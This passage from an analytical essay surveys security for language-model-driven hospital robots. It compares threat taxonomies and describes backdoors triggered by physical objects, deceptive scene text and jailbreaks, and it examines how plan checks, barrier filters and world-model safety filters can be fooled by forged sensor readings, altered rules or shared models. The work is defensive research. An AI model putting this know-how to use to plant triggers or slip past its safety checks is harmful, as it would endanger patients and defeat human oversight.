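The survey also shows how a category can look better defended than it is. Several of the training-time defences it describes deal with ordinary mistakes. Safe-Night VLA adds thermal and depth sensing so that a robot can perceive conditions that a normal camera misses. EvoVLA rewards real progress through the stages of a long task, because models can otherwise treat superficial signs of progress as success. Li, Yin and colleagues include such work because better training signals make unsafe shortcuts less likely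 to form. But thermal sensing does not detect poisoned demonstrations, and a robot maker could adopt several methods from this category without checking for a backdoor.

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also separates attacks on training from attacks on deployed models. This distinction is one of five dimensions, alongside the type of AI system and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main diagram groups attacks by goal, such as making a system unavailable or extracting private data. The taxonomy therefore doesn't support using origin as the main way to organise security, but it does support considering defences against evasion and poisoning separately, because the countermeasures it gives for each are mostly different.

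Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) make the point more directly in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, writing that defences that work in one phase of a system's life "may be irrelevant or insufficient at another". They contrast data poisoning, which happens during training, with prompt injection, which threatens deployed systems. They place prompt injection detection under runtime security, and model scanning and provenance tracking under supply-chain security. Their statement is a design principle rather than an experimental result, and Cisco has a commercial interest in such categories because it sells security products.

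Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by the direction of influence between data and models rather than by origin. They put poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks in one class because each uses data to compromise a model. They argue that studying threats in isolation hides the links between them. Poisoning, for example, can make it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Such links are a good reason for security teams to talk to each other. But for a robot maker deciding on repairs, the class combines very different problems, because poisoning and harmful fine-tuning alter the model's weights and a jailbreak does not.

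Article 15(5) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers both kinds of threat. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning (manipulated training data), model poisoning (manipulated pre-trained components), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Under the working definition, data and model poisoning are endogenous threats and adversarial examples are exogenous.

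The article gives less support to the argument about responsibility, because it does not assign these threats to different parties. It divides them mainly by cause, with paragraph 4 covering errors, faults and inconsistencies and paragraph 5 covering attackers. This division does not show where in the system a problem occurs, since, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out, both adversarial and non-adversarial factors can affect a model, its input data or its training data.

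Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. It also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. If the hospital robot counts as high-risk machinery, it will instead have to meet equivalent requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

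The Act also leaves a gap for systems that remain directly under it. Once a company has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not address whether a new checkpoint is a significant change, which could determine whether a regularly updated fleet has to meet the new requirements.

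### Would timing alone be enough?

Researchers and standards bodies already divide attacks into training time and inference time. For a robot with fixed weights, no memory and no updates, the terms "endogenous" and "exogenous" add little to this division. They sort attacks in nearly the same way, because poisoning happens before deployment, while adversarial patches and false instructions come after it.

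Something that arrives during operation can become part of the system if the system learns from it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and the company took it offline. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which Google continually updated with new messages. Attackers also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, so that it would misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues point out that all three attacks came after the first release and relied on the model being updated.

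These attacks happened after the systems were deployed, but blocking further messages would not have undone what the models had already learned. Physical systems can have the same weakness. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent data because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal.

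The sceptic can fairly reply that retraining after release is still training. Vassilev and colleagues themselves classify these incidents as poisoning. But "training time" then means any time the weights change, which is close to a definition based on where the fault is.

Other cases fit a timeline poorly even with that adjustment. Someone who replaces a checkpoint on an update server acts after training has finished and before the robot begins its next task. A backdoor is planted at one time and triggered at another, but the fault that the maker has to remove is in the weights throughout. A policy that never learned to grip a wet tube involves no attack that could be placed on a timeline, although its fault is also in the weights.

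The EU AI Act deals with continued learning separately, in Article 15(4), which requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The provision addresses accidental bias, but deliberate poisoning follows the same path, in which something that happens during use changes how the system behaves afterwards.

Like a simple timeline, the working definition has a cut-off in time, but it also depends on where the fault is stored. After an incident, a maintenance team has to decide whether to remove something from the ward, replace something in the robot, or do both, and they may not be able to decide this from the date of the attack.

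## The case for tracing attacks from their point of entry

An endogenous fault is one that was in the robot when the task began. Classifying it this way leaves out who put it there, what triggered it, and which parts of the robot it passed through on its way to the motors. Several research groups therefore think two classes are too few, and trace each attack along its path instead. Another group argues that many failures have no point of entry.

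### Seven stages and five phases

Liu, Chen and colleagues organise their survey by seven stages in the life of a robot that uses a world model:

1. Data construction and pretraining. Developers gather demonstrations, video, maps and simulator output, any of which an attacker can poison.
2. Model training and representation. The model learns how to summarise what it perceives and which outcomes to treat as costly. A malicious adapter can distort both.
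3. State grounding. The robot turns sensor readings and visible text into a description of the present. False laser echoes and misleading signs take effect here.
4. Dynamic prediction and imagination. The world model predicts what would follow each possible action. An attacker can corrupt the map or object positions on which the prediction depends.
5. Trajectory evaluation and action selection. The planner ranks the predicted futures. An attacker who changes the ranking can leave most of the predictions looking plausible.
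6. Execution and feedback. The robot moves, and the result becomes new experience.
7. Long-term agentic extension. Memory, tools, maps and software updates add to what the robot treats as knowledge.

A backdoor passes through several of these stages, so Liu, Chen and colleagues also divide its life cycle into five phases. In the earlier example of the yellow tag, the attacker carries out the implantation phase by adding recordings that pair the tag with a harmful movement, such as a swing of the arm. The dormancy phase lasts through training and the maker's tests. Activation occurs when someone hangs a yellow tag on a trolley and the camera captures it.

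In the fourth phase, expression, the backdoor affects the robot's decisions. It would appear as a wrong movement in a VLA, but it may appear earlier, as a wrong forecast, in a robot with a world model. The model might leave a nurse out of the predicted scene or score the swing too favorably, and the planner's choice of the swing would then look justified. Such a model can predict well on average and fail only when the tag is present. In the final phase, reinforcement, the robot stores the result as legitimate experience, which may influence later training.

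A defender can interrupt the same attack at several phases. Liu, Chen and colleagues arrange defences along the lifecycle too, from provenance records for demonstrations to checks on proposed movements and audits of the robot's logs. If the maker of the hospital robot missed the poisoned recordings, it could still stop the arm, and if that failed, it could still keep the incident out of the next training set. Classifying the attack as "endogenous" directs a defender only to the earliest of these opportunities.

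The evidence for the full sequence is patchy. Liu, Chen and colleagues assemble it from separate studies. They say that poisoned feedback and backdoors that survive fine-tuning have each been studied in isolated experiments with their own set-ups, which makes the results hard to compare. They found no reusable benchmark for the training stage. They ask experimenters to state where an attack enters and what it corrupts, to log the robot's predictions alongside its actual movements, and to keep measuring after the attack ends. They present the lifecycle as a complement to classification by origin.

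### The first boundary an attacker crosses

Liu, Guo and colleagues, at Wuhan University, object that names such as "backdoor" and "prompt injection" describe a technique but not how the attacker got in. An injected prompt, for instance, could come from the user, a screen on the wall, a retrieved document or another robot. The researchers therefore classify an attack by the first trust boundary the attacker compromises. A trust boundary is a point where information enters a part of the system that gives it more authority, as when the words on a notice become part of a robot's plan.

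Their full record of an attack has four parts:

attack = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

B₀ is the first compromised boundary, M is the mechanism, P is the path through the rest of the system, and E is the final effect. Suppose a visitor posts a notice instructing the hospital robot to deliver a sample to the wrong floor. The camera works and the robot reads the words correctly, so B₀ is the physical scene. M is prompt injection, P runs through the plan to the movement commands, and E is the misdelivered sample.

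If the visitor instead dazzles the camera with a lamp, B₀ is the sensor, even if the sample ends up in the same place. The two attacks need different repairs. A better camera would not stop the robot from following the notice, because the robot would still lack a rule about who may change its destination. Adding that rule would not protect it from the lamp.

Under this rule, a backdoor belongs to the supply chain even if the camera sees its trigger, because the attacker first acted on the data or the model. For attacks that seem to fit in several places, Liu, Guo and colleagues provide twelve questions in a fixed order, and the analyst stops at the first "yes". The first question is whether anyone introduced malicious influence during training, fine-tuning, or the distribution of a model or component.

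The questions correspond to twelve attack surfaces. The table shows how many records Liu, Guo and colleagues assign to each. The collection runs to 15 August 2026 and contains 58 attack records and 61 defence records. A record can count towards several surfaces.

| Attack surface | What the attacker reaches | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Training data, checkpoints, adapters, components | 16 | 12 |
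| User instructions | The channel for authorised tasks | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | Stored history, retrieved documents, tool results | 2 | 2 |
| Physical scene | Signs, labels and screens that the robot reads correctly | 10 | 5 |
| Sensors | Raw images, sound, laser signals | 29 | 20 |
| World state | Object positions, location, joint readings | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | Written reasoning, attention, hidden representations | 12 | 10 |
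| Task planning | Goals, routes, order of steps | 17 | 22 |
| Action interfaces | Code, tool calls, movement commands | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware and network | Robot software messages, passwords, cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Other robots | Messages and shared memory | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control | Motors, stopping, availability | 5 | 18 |

### What the counts measure

Attack research concentrates on sensors and action interfaces, each of which appears in half of the attack records. Defence research concentrates more heavily on actions, which 46 of the 61 defence records cover. Memory appears in two attack records and two defence records. Middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's parts, appears in six attack records and only two defence records.

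Liu, Guo and colleagues warn against treating these paper counts as a ranking of danger, because they reflect what researchers have chosen to study. VLAs are popular, and it is fairly easy to measure how an altered image changes a movement. Memory, cloud services and fleets of robots may matter more in commercial use than their small counts suggest. The field is also young, and 30 of the 58 attack records date from 2026.

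The counts are also a limited guide to where attacks enter. The 58 attack records carry 149 surface labels because each record lists later targets along with the entry point, and the survey's appendix does not mark which label is the entry point. All 29 records with the action-interface label have at least one other label, and many of those attacks began with a camera image or a poisoned dataset and reached the action interface later. Eight of the ten records for the physical scene also carry the sensor label, so the totals do not separate misleading signs from corrupted images, although the classification rule does.

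Attacks and defences are also hard to compare. Liu, Guo and colleagues class 22 defence records, but only three attack records, as adjacent work from areas such as driving and navigation, or as methods that could transfer to robots run by large models. Some of the defences detect failed grasps or help a robot recover from ordinary mistakes. Not all of the 46 defence records for action interfaces are therefore defences tested against an attacker.

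### Recording several dimensions at once

Research on software agents has produced a similar objection to single labels. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and declines to classify threats as exclusively "internal" or "external". In one of its examples, a malicious document arrives from outside, misleads the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later causes an unauthorised action, so each label describes only part of the attack.

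One classification gives each threat four sets of labels: the part of the system it affects, the boundaries involved, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it. The boundary label alone doesn't distinguish between some attacks on groups of agents. In one, an attacker alters messages between agents so that the agents give wrong answers. In a second, one agent extracts personal information from another. Both use the boundary between agents, but the first damages the agents' goals and the second breaches confidentiality. A defender who recorded only the boundary might protect the messages from tampering and leave the private information exposed.

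Baek and colleagues state that their labels do not encode the order of events or what caused what. If "memory" and "planning" both appear in a record, a reader cannot tell whether a false memory led to a bad plan or the reverse. The path in the Wuhan record would be more useful for investigating the hospital robot.

The review also covers implanted faults less fully. Baek and colleagues left out studies of poisoned training data unless the attack involved something specific to agents, such as planning or tool use. They looked more closely at 22 studies with public code, data or other materials. Sixteen of these tested single agents, but they caution that such totals describe their selection, not the whole field. Only one of the 11 benchmarks they examined concerns embodied agents.

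### Failures with no point of entry

Tracing an attack assumes that something got in. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that a significant class of failures comes instead from mismatches between components, each of which may be working as designed. They describe a robot with three layers. A language model picks a goal, a planner finds a path to it, and a controller drives the motors. In simplified form:

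g* = the goal g that scores highest given the instruction

τ* = the path τ with the lowest planning cost, given g* and the estimated state

u* = the motor commands u with the lowest control cost, given τ* and the estimated state

Each layer can find the best answer to its own problem and the combined result can still be dangerous, because information is lost between layers. Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot, "Take this to the laboratory, and go gently because the cap is loose." The language model interprets the whole request correctly but passes on only the destination. The planner picks the fastest route, which crosses a raised door strip. The controller follows that route accurately and spills the sample, because the warning about the cap never reached it.

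Ma and colleagues point out that a plan can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe. For example, grasping a fragile glass quickly may require more acceleration than friction allows. They also describe a related problem, in which an action that seemed safe when the robot chose it has a different result when carried out. The language model may update its view of the surroundings slowly while the controller acts many times a second, so the robot can follow a plan that assumes a corridor is still empty. They cite EARBench, a set of tests in which language-model planners often achieved their goals with plans that involved unstable placements, excessive speed or dangerous closeness to people.

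These examples show a limit of any scheme based on entry. The spilled sample involves no attacker, no first compromised boundary and no moment of implantation. The remedy is to change the information the layers pass to one another, for example by sending a speed limit along with the destination.

The argument is weaker as an account of how robots usually fail, because Ma and colleagues draw it from other researchers' experiments and do not estimate how many accidents involve mismatches. Some of their cases also fit the older classes. If a planner ignores friction because its training text rarely mentioned it, the fault is in the model's weights, so it is endogenous under the working definition. The lost warning is harder to classify because it depends on how engineers connected the parts.

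### A backdoor and a sign under each scheme

Two published attacks enter at different points. GoBA poisons a VLA's training data so that a physical object in the workspace triggers a harmful movement that the attacker chose. CHAI uses deceptive text in the scene, such as a misleading road sign, to make a drone or self-driving car follow the attacker's command.

Some entries in the table are published classifications, and others are reconstructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues list CHAI under state grounding, while the path for GoBA is inferred from their five phases. The entries for the first boundary come from applying the Wuhan rule. Neither attack is among the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues analysed in detail, so the row for their scheme applies their labels to new cases. The last row comes directly from Ma and colleagues.

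| Scheme | GoBA | CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Endogenous | Exogenous |
| Lifecycle stage | Enters in data construction, activates in state grounding, affects action selection | State grounding |
| First compromised boundary | Supply chain | Physical scene |
| Several dimensions | Affects the supply chain and planning; crosses the supply-chain and environment boundaries; violates goal integrity and physical safety | Affects planning; crosses the environment boundary; violates goal integrity and the agent's judgement of whom to trust |
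| Surface and violated trust | Physical objects; trust that the surroundings are harmless | Scene text; trust that visible text is true |

In the first three schemes, GoBA begins before the robot starts work and CHAI begins afterwards. Ma and colleagues are less clear, because their text discusses GoBA among attacks on training and fine-tuning, but their summary table assigns both GoBA and CHAI to the physical and inference stages. A team that relied on the table's classification might search the room for a suspicious object and leave the poisoned weights in place.

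CHAI is also harder to classify than its entry suggests. The robot reads the sign's text correctly, so the Wuhan rule assigns the attack to the physical scene. But CHAI's designers optimised the lettering, rotation and colour of the text to make models more likely to obey it. This gives the sign something in common with an adversarial patch, which the rule assigns to the sensors.

### How much of the distinction by origin survives

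The first step in the Wuhan procedure is to check whether someone wrote malicious influence into the model or its data beforehand. If so, the attack belongs to the supply chain. Otherwise it belongs to one of eleven surfaces that an attacker can reach while the robot is in use. This first step is very close to the test that separates endogenous from exogenous threats, so the procedure mostly refines that distinction. It leaves all implanted threats in one group, however, so a poisoned recording, a malicious adapter and a replaced checkpoint share a surface. A maker trying to find an implanted fault would learn more from classifying attacks by lifecycle stage, which separates data collection from model training.

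The two schemes classify some stored information differently. In a contextual backdoor, an attacker poisons the worked examples that a language-model planner uses, without changing the model's weights. If those examples are already in the robot's stored data when the task starts, the threat is endogenous under the working definition. Liu, Guo and colleagues discuss the attack under context and memory, a runtime surface, though their appendix also gives it the supply-chain label.

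The working definition also covers cases that the Wuhan rule leaves out. For example, a policy that never learned to grip a wet tube has an endogenous fault, even though no attacker compromised a boundary. Liu, Guo and colleagues treat such failures as safety problems and use their attack surfaces only for deliberate attacks. A hospital that recorded incidents only by these surfaces would have no category for the most common reason a sample gets dropped.

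Liu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that applying the rule takes judgement, especially when one network handles perception, reasoning and action together. An altered image always changes something inside such a network, so an analyst has to decide whether the attacker was targeting the robot's reasoning or merely disturbed it. The researchers worry that internal reasoning could become an "unfalsifiable catch-all category".

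Even the supply-chain class has a doubtful member, VLALeaks, which has no other label. VLALeaks studies whether an outsider can tell which records a VLA learned from. The attack extracts information about the training data but writes nothing into it, so the answer to the opening question seems to be "no".

An update to robots already on the wards raises a similar difficulty. The survey's definition of the supply-chain surface only includes attacks before deployment, while the opening question covers any tampering with a model's distribution. If an intruder uses a stolen password to replace the checkpoint on an update server, the attack could therefore count under the supply chain or under middleware and network. The label matters less to the maker than the rest of the record, which would show that the password needs changing and that every robot that installed the update must have its old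 weights restored.

Liu, Guo and colleagues group defences by where each one intervenes, what information it relies on and whether it can offer guarantees while the robot is running. They do not use their twelve surfaces for this grouping, because a single defence may protect against attacks that entered in several ways.

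## The case for checking actions whatever the cause

Suppose the hospital robot's arm is about to swing into a nurse. A poisoned recording, a notice on the wall or an accidental gap in the training data could each cause this, and a component that blocks the movement protects the nurse in all three cases. Such an action check sits between the policy and the motors, and judges the proposed movement without any information about its cause. Most of the defence records that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected already cover this part of the robot.

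If these checks worked perfectly, a robot maker would have little reason to sort threats by origin. The movements that injure people are easier to list than the ways to mislead a model, since attackers keep finding new ones. A check also needs no retraining, which suits a maker that has downloaded a checkpoint and cannot tell what is in it. This argument against sorting by origin is a reconstruction, because several of the best-tested checks came from engineers who mainly wanted to correct ordinary mistakes.

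### Checking the plan

One kind of check reads the plan before the robot moves. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which protects robots that a language model directs through commands such as "go to region 2". It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, a designer writes general rules in English, such as "do not harm people", and lists the commands the robot can carry out.
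2. While the robot works, a second language model receives the rules and the robot's current map of rooms, objects and people. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious prompt cannot reach it directly.
3. The second model reasons through the rules one at a time and turns each into a formula about the robot's commands. If the map shows a spill in a corridor, the formula might mean "never enter that corridor".
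4. A conventional program tests the planned commands against the formulas. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot carries it out. If not, the program substitutes a plan that does.

The formulas use linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies the formulas regardless of what the planner proposed. The proof does not cover the third step, where the second model may write the wrong formula.

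The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. In simulation, an automated jailbreak method called RoboPAIR made the unprotected planner comply in 92.3% of attempts. With RoboGuard, the rate was 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state and adapt to it. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the rate from 100% to 0% across 35 harmful prompts. It stopped none of the harmless tasks, though there were only ten. Each check took one language-model query and about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that such models process.

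The remaining failures came from the third step. In some scenes, for instance, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

An earlier system, described in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), has a human expert verify the formulas before the robot uses them. A program then checks each action the planner proposes, and the planner receives an explanation of any violation so it can try another action. In simulated household tasks with verified formulas, the robot never broke a rule and completed 98% of tasks. Without verification, it obeyed the rules in 84% of navigation runs and completed only 76%, partly because the language model had mistranslated some rules. A mistranslated rule can therefore allow violations and also block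 legitimate work.

Both systems depend on accurate information about the surroundings. Yang and colleagues took the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would make RoboGuard fail.

### Checking the movement

A plan that says "go to the counter" does not say how close the arm may pass to someone's face. For that, engineers can use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly a robot may use up its safety margin. They define a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and require that

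rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the policy's own:

minimise ‖u − u from the policy‖², subject to the condition above

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

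If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 1 per second, the maximum closing speed is αh, so a robot 0.5 metres away may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. The filter reduces a policy command of 0.8 metres per second to 0.5 and leaves a command of 0.3 unchanged. At 0.1 metres the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and under ideal conditions the robot never touches the obstacle.

Now suppose an attacker forges the distance reading, so that the robot is still 0.5 metres away but the sensor reports 2 metres. The filter permits 2 metres per second, at which the robot would hit the obstacle in a quarter of a second. The filter calculates correctly from either reading. It works the same way whether the command came from a nurse's request, a poisoned checkpoint or a false notice, but it depends on a reliable source for the distance reading. A spoofed laser scanner would be an exogenous threat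 and a depth model that never learned to detect glass doors an endogenous one, and either could produce the false 2 metres. A forged reading of 5 centimetres would slow the robot almost to a stop, so an attacker could also use the check to keep the robot from doing its job.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to an existing VLA. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to get in the way, and cameras measure its position. The filter then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in two ellipsoids and uses the gap between them as h. In 1,600 simulated runs, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm knocked over fewer things that then got in its way. The filter's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step.

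In theory, AEGIS guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle, but the guarantee assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as misidentifying an object or underestimating its shape, and some to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. They also noticed that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and failed the task.

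Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the design to the wrist and forearm and tracked obstacles as they moved. Across six simulated conditions, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.62% to 27.27%, and task success barely changed. A run counted as a collision if the obstacle shifted by more than a millimetre. On a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. The barrier calculation took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps, while a typical call to the policy took 177 milliseconds.

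Avoiding the obstacle often meant not finishing the job. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs that were safe but unsuccessful rose from 1.5% to about 22%. Many of these runs would otherwise have ended in a collision, so they were not all false stops.

Agarwal also measured how the collision rate depends on knowing where the obstacle is. When the obstacle moved 30 centimetres, the rate was 30.3% if the filter kept using the original position, 22.4% with tracking and 18.4% with exact positions from the simulator. Many collisions remained even with exact positions because the filter only approximates the arm's motion and does not cover the elbow or upper arm.

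Two design choices would be a bigger concern for a hospital. The system picks one hazard at the start of a task, so the barrier would not protect a person who walked up later. And if the calculation has no solution, the robot carries out the policy's original command. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but a robot near patients would need a tested fallback, such as stopping.

### Predicting what an action will do

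Some dangers are hard to express as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A spill is difficult to define with a formula, so they used a world model.

Like V-JEPA 2-AC, the filter turns the camera images into a numerical summary, z, and uses the world model to predict the summary that would follow the proposed action. A learned score, V, estimates whether the robot could still avoid a spill from that predicted state. If V is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid failure takes over.

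In simplified form, the score satisfies

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the best V the robot can reach in the next step

where ℓ(z) is negative if the summary already shows a failure. V is therefore negative if the sweets have spilled, or if every available action leads to a spill. In a simulated version with blocks instead of sweets, V became negative halfway through a bad movement, when the blocks had only begun to tip.

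The experiments on the real arm come close to testing the claim that the cause of a command does not matter. The same filter overrode a human operator who pulled the bag up too sharply and also worked on a policy with an endogenous fault. That policy had learned from demonstrations in which people lifted bags by the closed end. The researchers had secretly sealed those bags on the inside, so nothing fell out during training, but when the policy handled open bags, they often spilled most of their contents. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, though about a quarter of runs still had one. It did not interfere with a third source of commands, a policy that had learned good technique. The experiments did not test the filter against a backdoor, because the faulty policy misbehaved all the time rather than only when a trigger appeared.

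Predictive filters can also be too cautious. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes one that prevents a spill but also stops the robot from lifting the bag. This happens partly because a filter trained only on "failed" and "not failed" labels may be unable to tell better actions from worse ones until just before a failure.

### How a predictive check can be misled

Liu, Chen and colleagues describe four ways to make a world model approve a dangerous action.

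An attacker can corrupt the observation that the world model uses. In one example, a sticker near a glass door makes the robot's vision system miss the door. The world model then predicts three seconds of clear floor and approves a movement into the glass. Its prediction would have been right if the door had not been there. Obstacles are hard to detect even without an attacker. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that collision rates stayed high on two tasks when a filter had to infer obstacles from images.

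The model's dynamics can be wrong, so that it predicts the wrong outcome from an accurate picture of the present. A corrupted map or the polished corridor in the earlier example could cause this. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a safety filter can fail where its world model lacks knowledge. Such gaps can also cause unnecessary stops. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a simulated car on data with no right turns, the filter treated a collision as unavoidable wherever only a right turn would prevent it.

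A check can approve an unsafe action if its rules have been changed. For example, if the robot takes its speed limit from text, a false notice that a ward is empty might raise that limit. The world model would correctly predict that the robot would pass a patient's bed at high speed, but the check would approve the action because it was using the wrong limit.

Finally, the model's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong. Many checks allow an action if its estimated risk is below some threshold, so if the model is overconfident, they can allow an action that poses an unfamiliar danger.

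Liu, Chen and colleagues call the result a "predictive safety illusion", because people and other software may rely on the approval. They propose measuring how often an action is "predicted safe but actually unsafe" and how often the check blocks safe actions. They found no public benchmark that records the predicted risk, the decision and the outcome together.

The measure also needs a clear denominator. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and the check approves 5 of those 20 and 900 of the 980 safe ones. Only 0.6% of the approved actions are dangerous, but the check has approved 25% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8% of the safe ones. In Nakamura and colleagues' results for the simulated car, before they removed the right turns, the situations that the filter wrongly marked as safe made up 0.3% of all situations and 1.4% of the dangerous ones.

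### What an independent check needs

Defenders can reply that these are reasons to build the check differently, with sensors that the policy does not use, conservative physical limits, and no model shared with the policy.

Independent sensors would help in the barrier example. If a camera measures 2 metres and a separate laser scanner measures 0.5 metres, the robot can use the shorter distance and stay below 0.5 metres per second. An attacker has to spoof both sensors, although a fault in either one can slow the robot unnecessarily.

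A fixed speed limit doesn't depend on any estimate of the surroundings. With a cap of 0.3 metres per second, a robot misled by the forged reading would still reach the obstacle, but after about 1.7 seconds instead of a quarter of a second. The cap gives a person more time to step back and makes any impact gentler, but it also slows the robot in an empty corridor.

The reason for avoiding shared models is partly arithmetic:

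chance of harm = chance that the policy proposes a dangerous action × chance that the check then approves it

If 1% of proposed actions are dangerous and the check approves 2% of those, one action in 5,000 does harm. But if a single fault causes both the bad proposal and the mistaken approval, the check could approve nearly 100% of the dangerous actions, and up to one action in 100 would do harm.

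In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared shared and separate models directly. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze in which a block, visible only in the camera images, appears at random. Each filter can stop the ball by braking, and the researchers set every threshold so that the filter should accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

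| What the filter uses | Dangerous actions accepted | Dangerous actions accepted where the block was the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own summary of the scene | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| A summary trained for both planning and safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate summary trained only for safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

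The planner's summary had left out the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one, while the separate filter did so in 86% of pairs. The ball reached as many goals with the separate filter as with no filter, although it hit the walls more often than it did with the other two filters.

The difference between the two columns of accepted dangers may matter most for security. All three filters came close to the 2% target on average, but the first accepted 15.3% of the dangers that the block caused. The statistical guarantee assumes that future dangers resemble those in the calibration data. An attacker would break that assumption by concentrating on the block.

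The experiment used one world model in one simulated maze, and even its best filter was only partly independent of the planner. The filter's separate summary came from the same images as the planner's summary, so it could recover information the planner had discarded but could not correct a forged image.

Other published checks also share components with the policies they protect. In Agarwal's test on a real arm, one camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reads one of the policy's own attention layers, which show the parts of an image that influence its output. Poisoned weights could distort that layer as well as the output. RoboGuard keeps the user's words away from its second language model, which protects that model from jailbreaks in the user's prompt. But in the experiments, the planner and the guard both ran on OpenAI's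 GPT-4o and used the same map. A backdoor in that model, or a false entry in the map, could have affected both.

How independent a check is therefore depends on the threat. Giving the check different inputs from the policy protects against many exogenous attacks, and giving it a different model protects against many endogenous ones. A maker needs to know which threats it is guarding against before deciding what to separate. It must also ask where the check came from, since a supplier can poison a safety model as easily as a policy.

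### Harms that no motion check can see

Suppose the robot brings a patient the wrong medicine. It drives slowly, keeps its distance from everyone, grips the bottle securely and sets it down gently. No motion check would catch the mistake, because every movement is safe.

In several of the harmful tasks in the RoboGuard tests, such as secretly watching someone or parking in front of an emergency exit, the robot can do harm without touching anything. A plan check can prevent this if it has a suitable rule, such as one about privacy. To stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine, the check would also need correct information about what the patient should receive. If someone has changed the pharmacy record, the wrong delivery will pass.

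Doing nothing can be harmful too. A stationary robot meets every barrier condition in a room where nothing else moves, but if it was supposed to take a blood sample to the laboratory, its failure to move may delay treatment. Some tasks also require contact, such as helping a patient stand up. Agarwal's filter does not cover these tasks because it treats the hazard as something the robot must never touch.

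Even when a check works, it leaves the original fault in place. In the earlier example of 5,000 robots, a poisoned checkpoint caused 15,000 swerves a day. A check that stopped 98% of them would still let through 300 a day, and each of the 14,700 it stopped would interrupt a delivery.

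## Can implanted faults be found and removed before deployment?

A separate programme against endogenous threats is worthwhile only if engineers can find implanted faults, or at least remove them, before a robot starts work. Much of the evidence comes from backdoors in VLAs. Since 2025 several groups have planted them in the best-known open models, and others have tried to remove them. So far the attacks work much better than the defences a robot maker could apply before shipping.

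### How training ties a trigger to a movement

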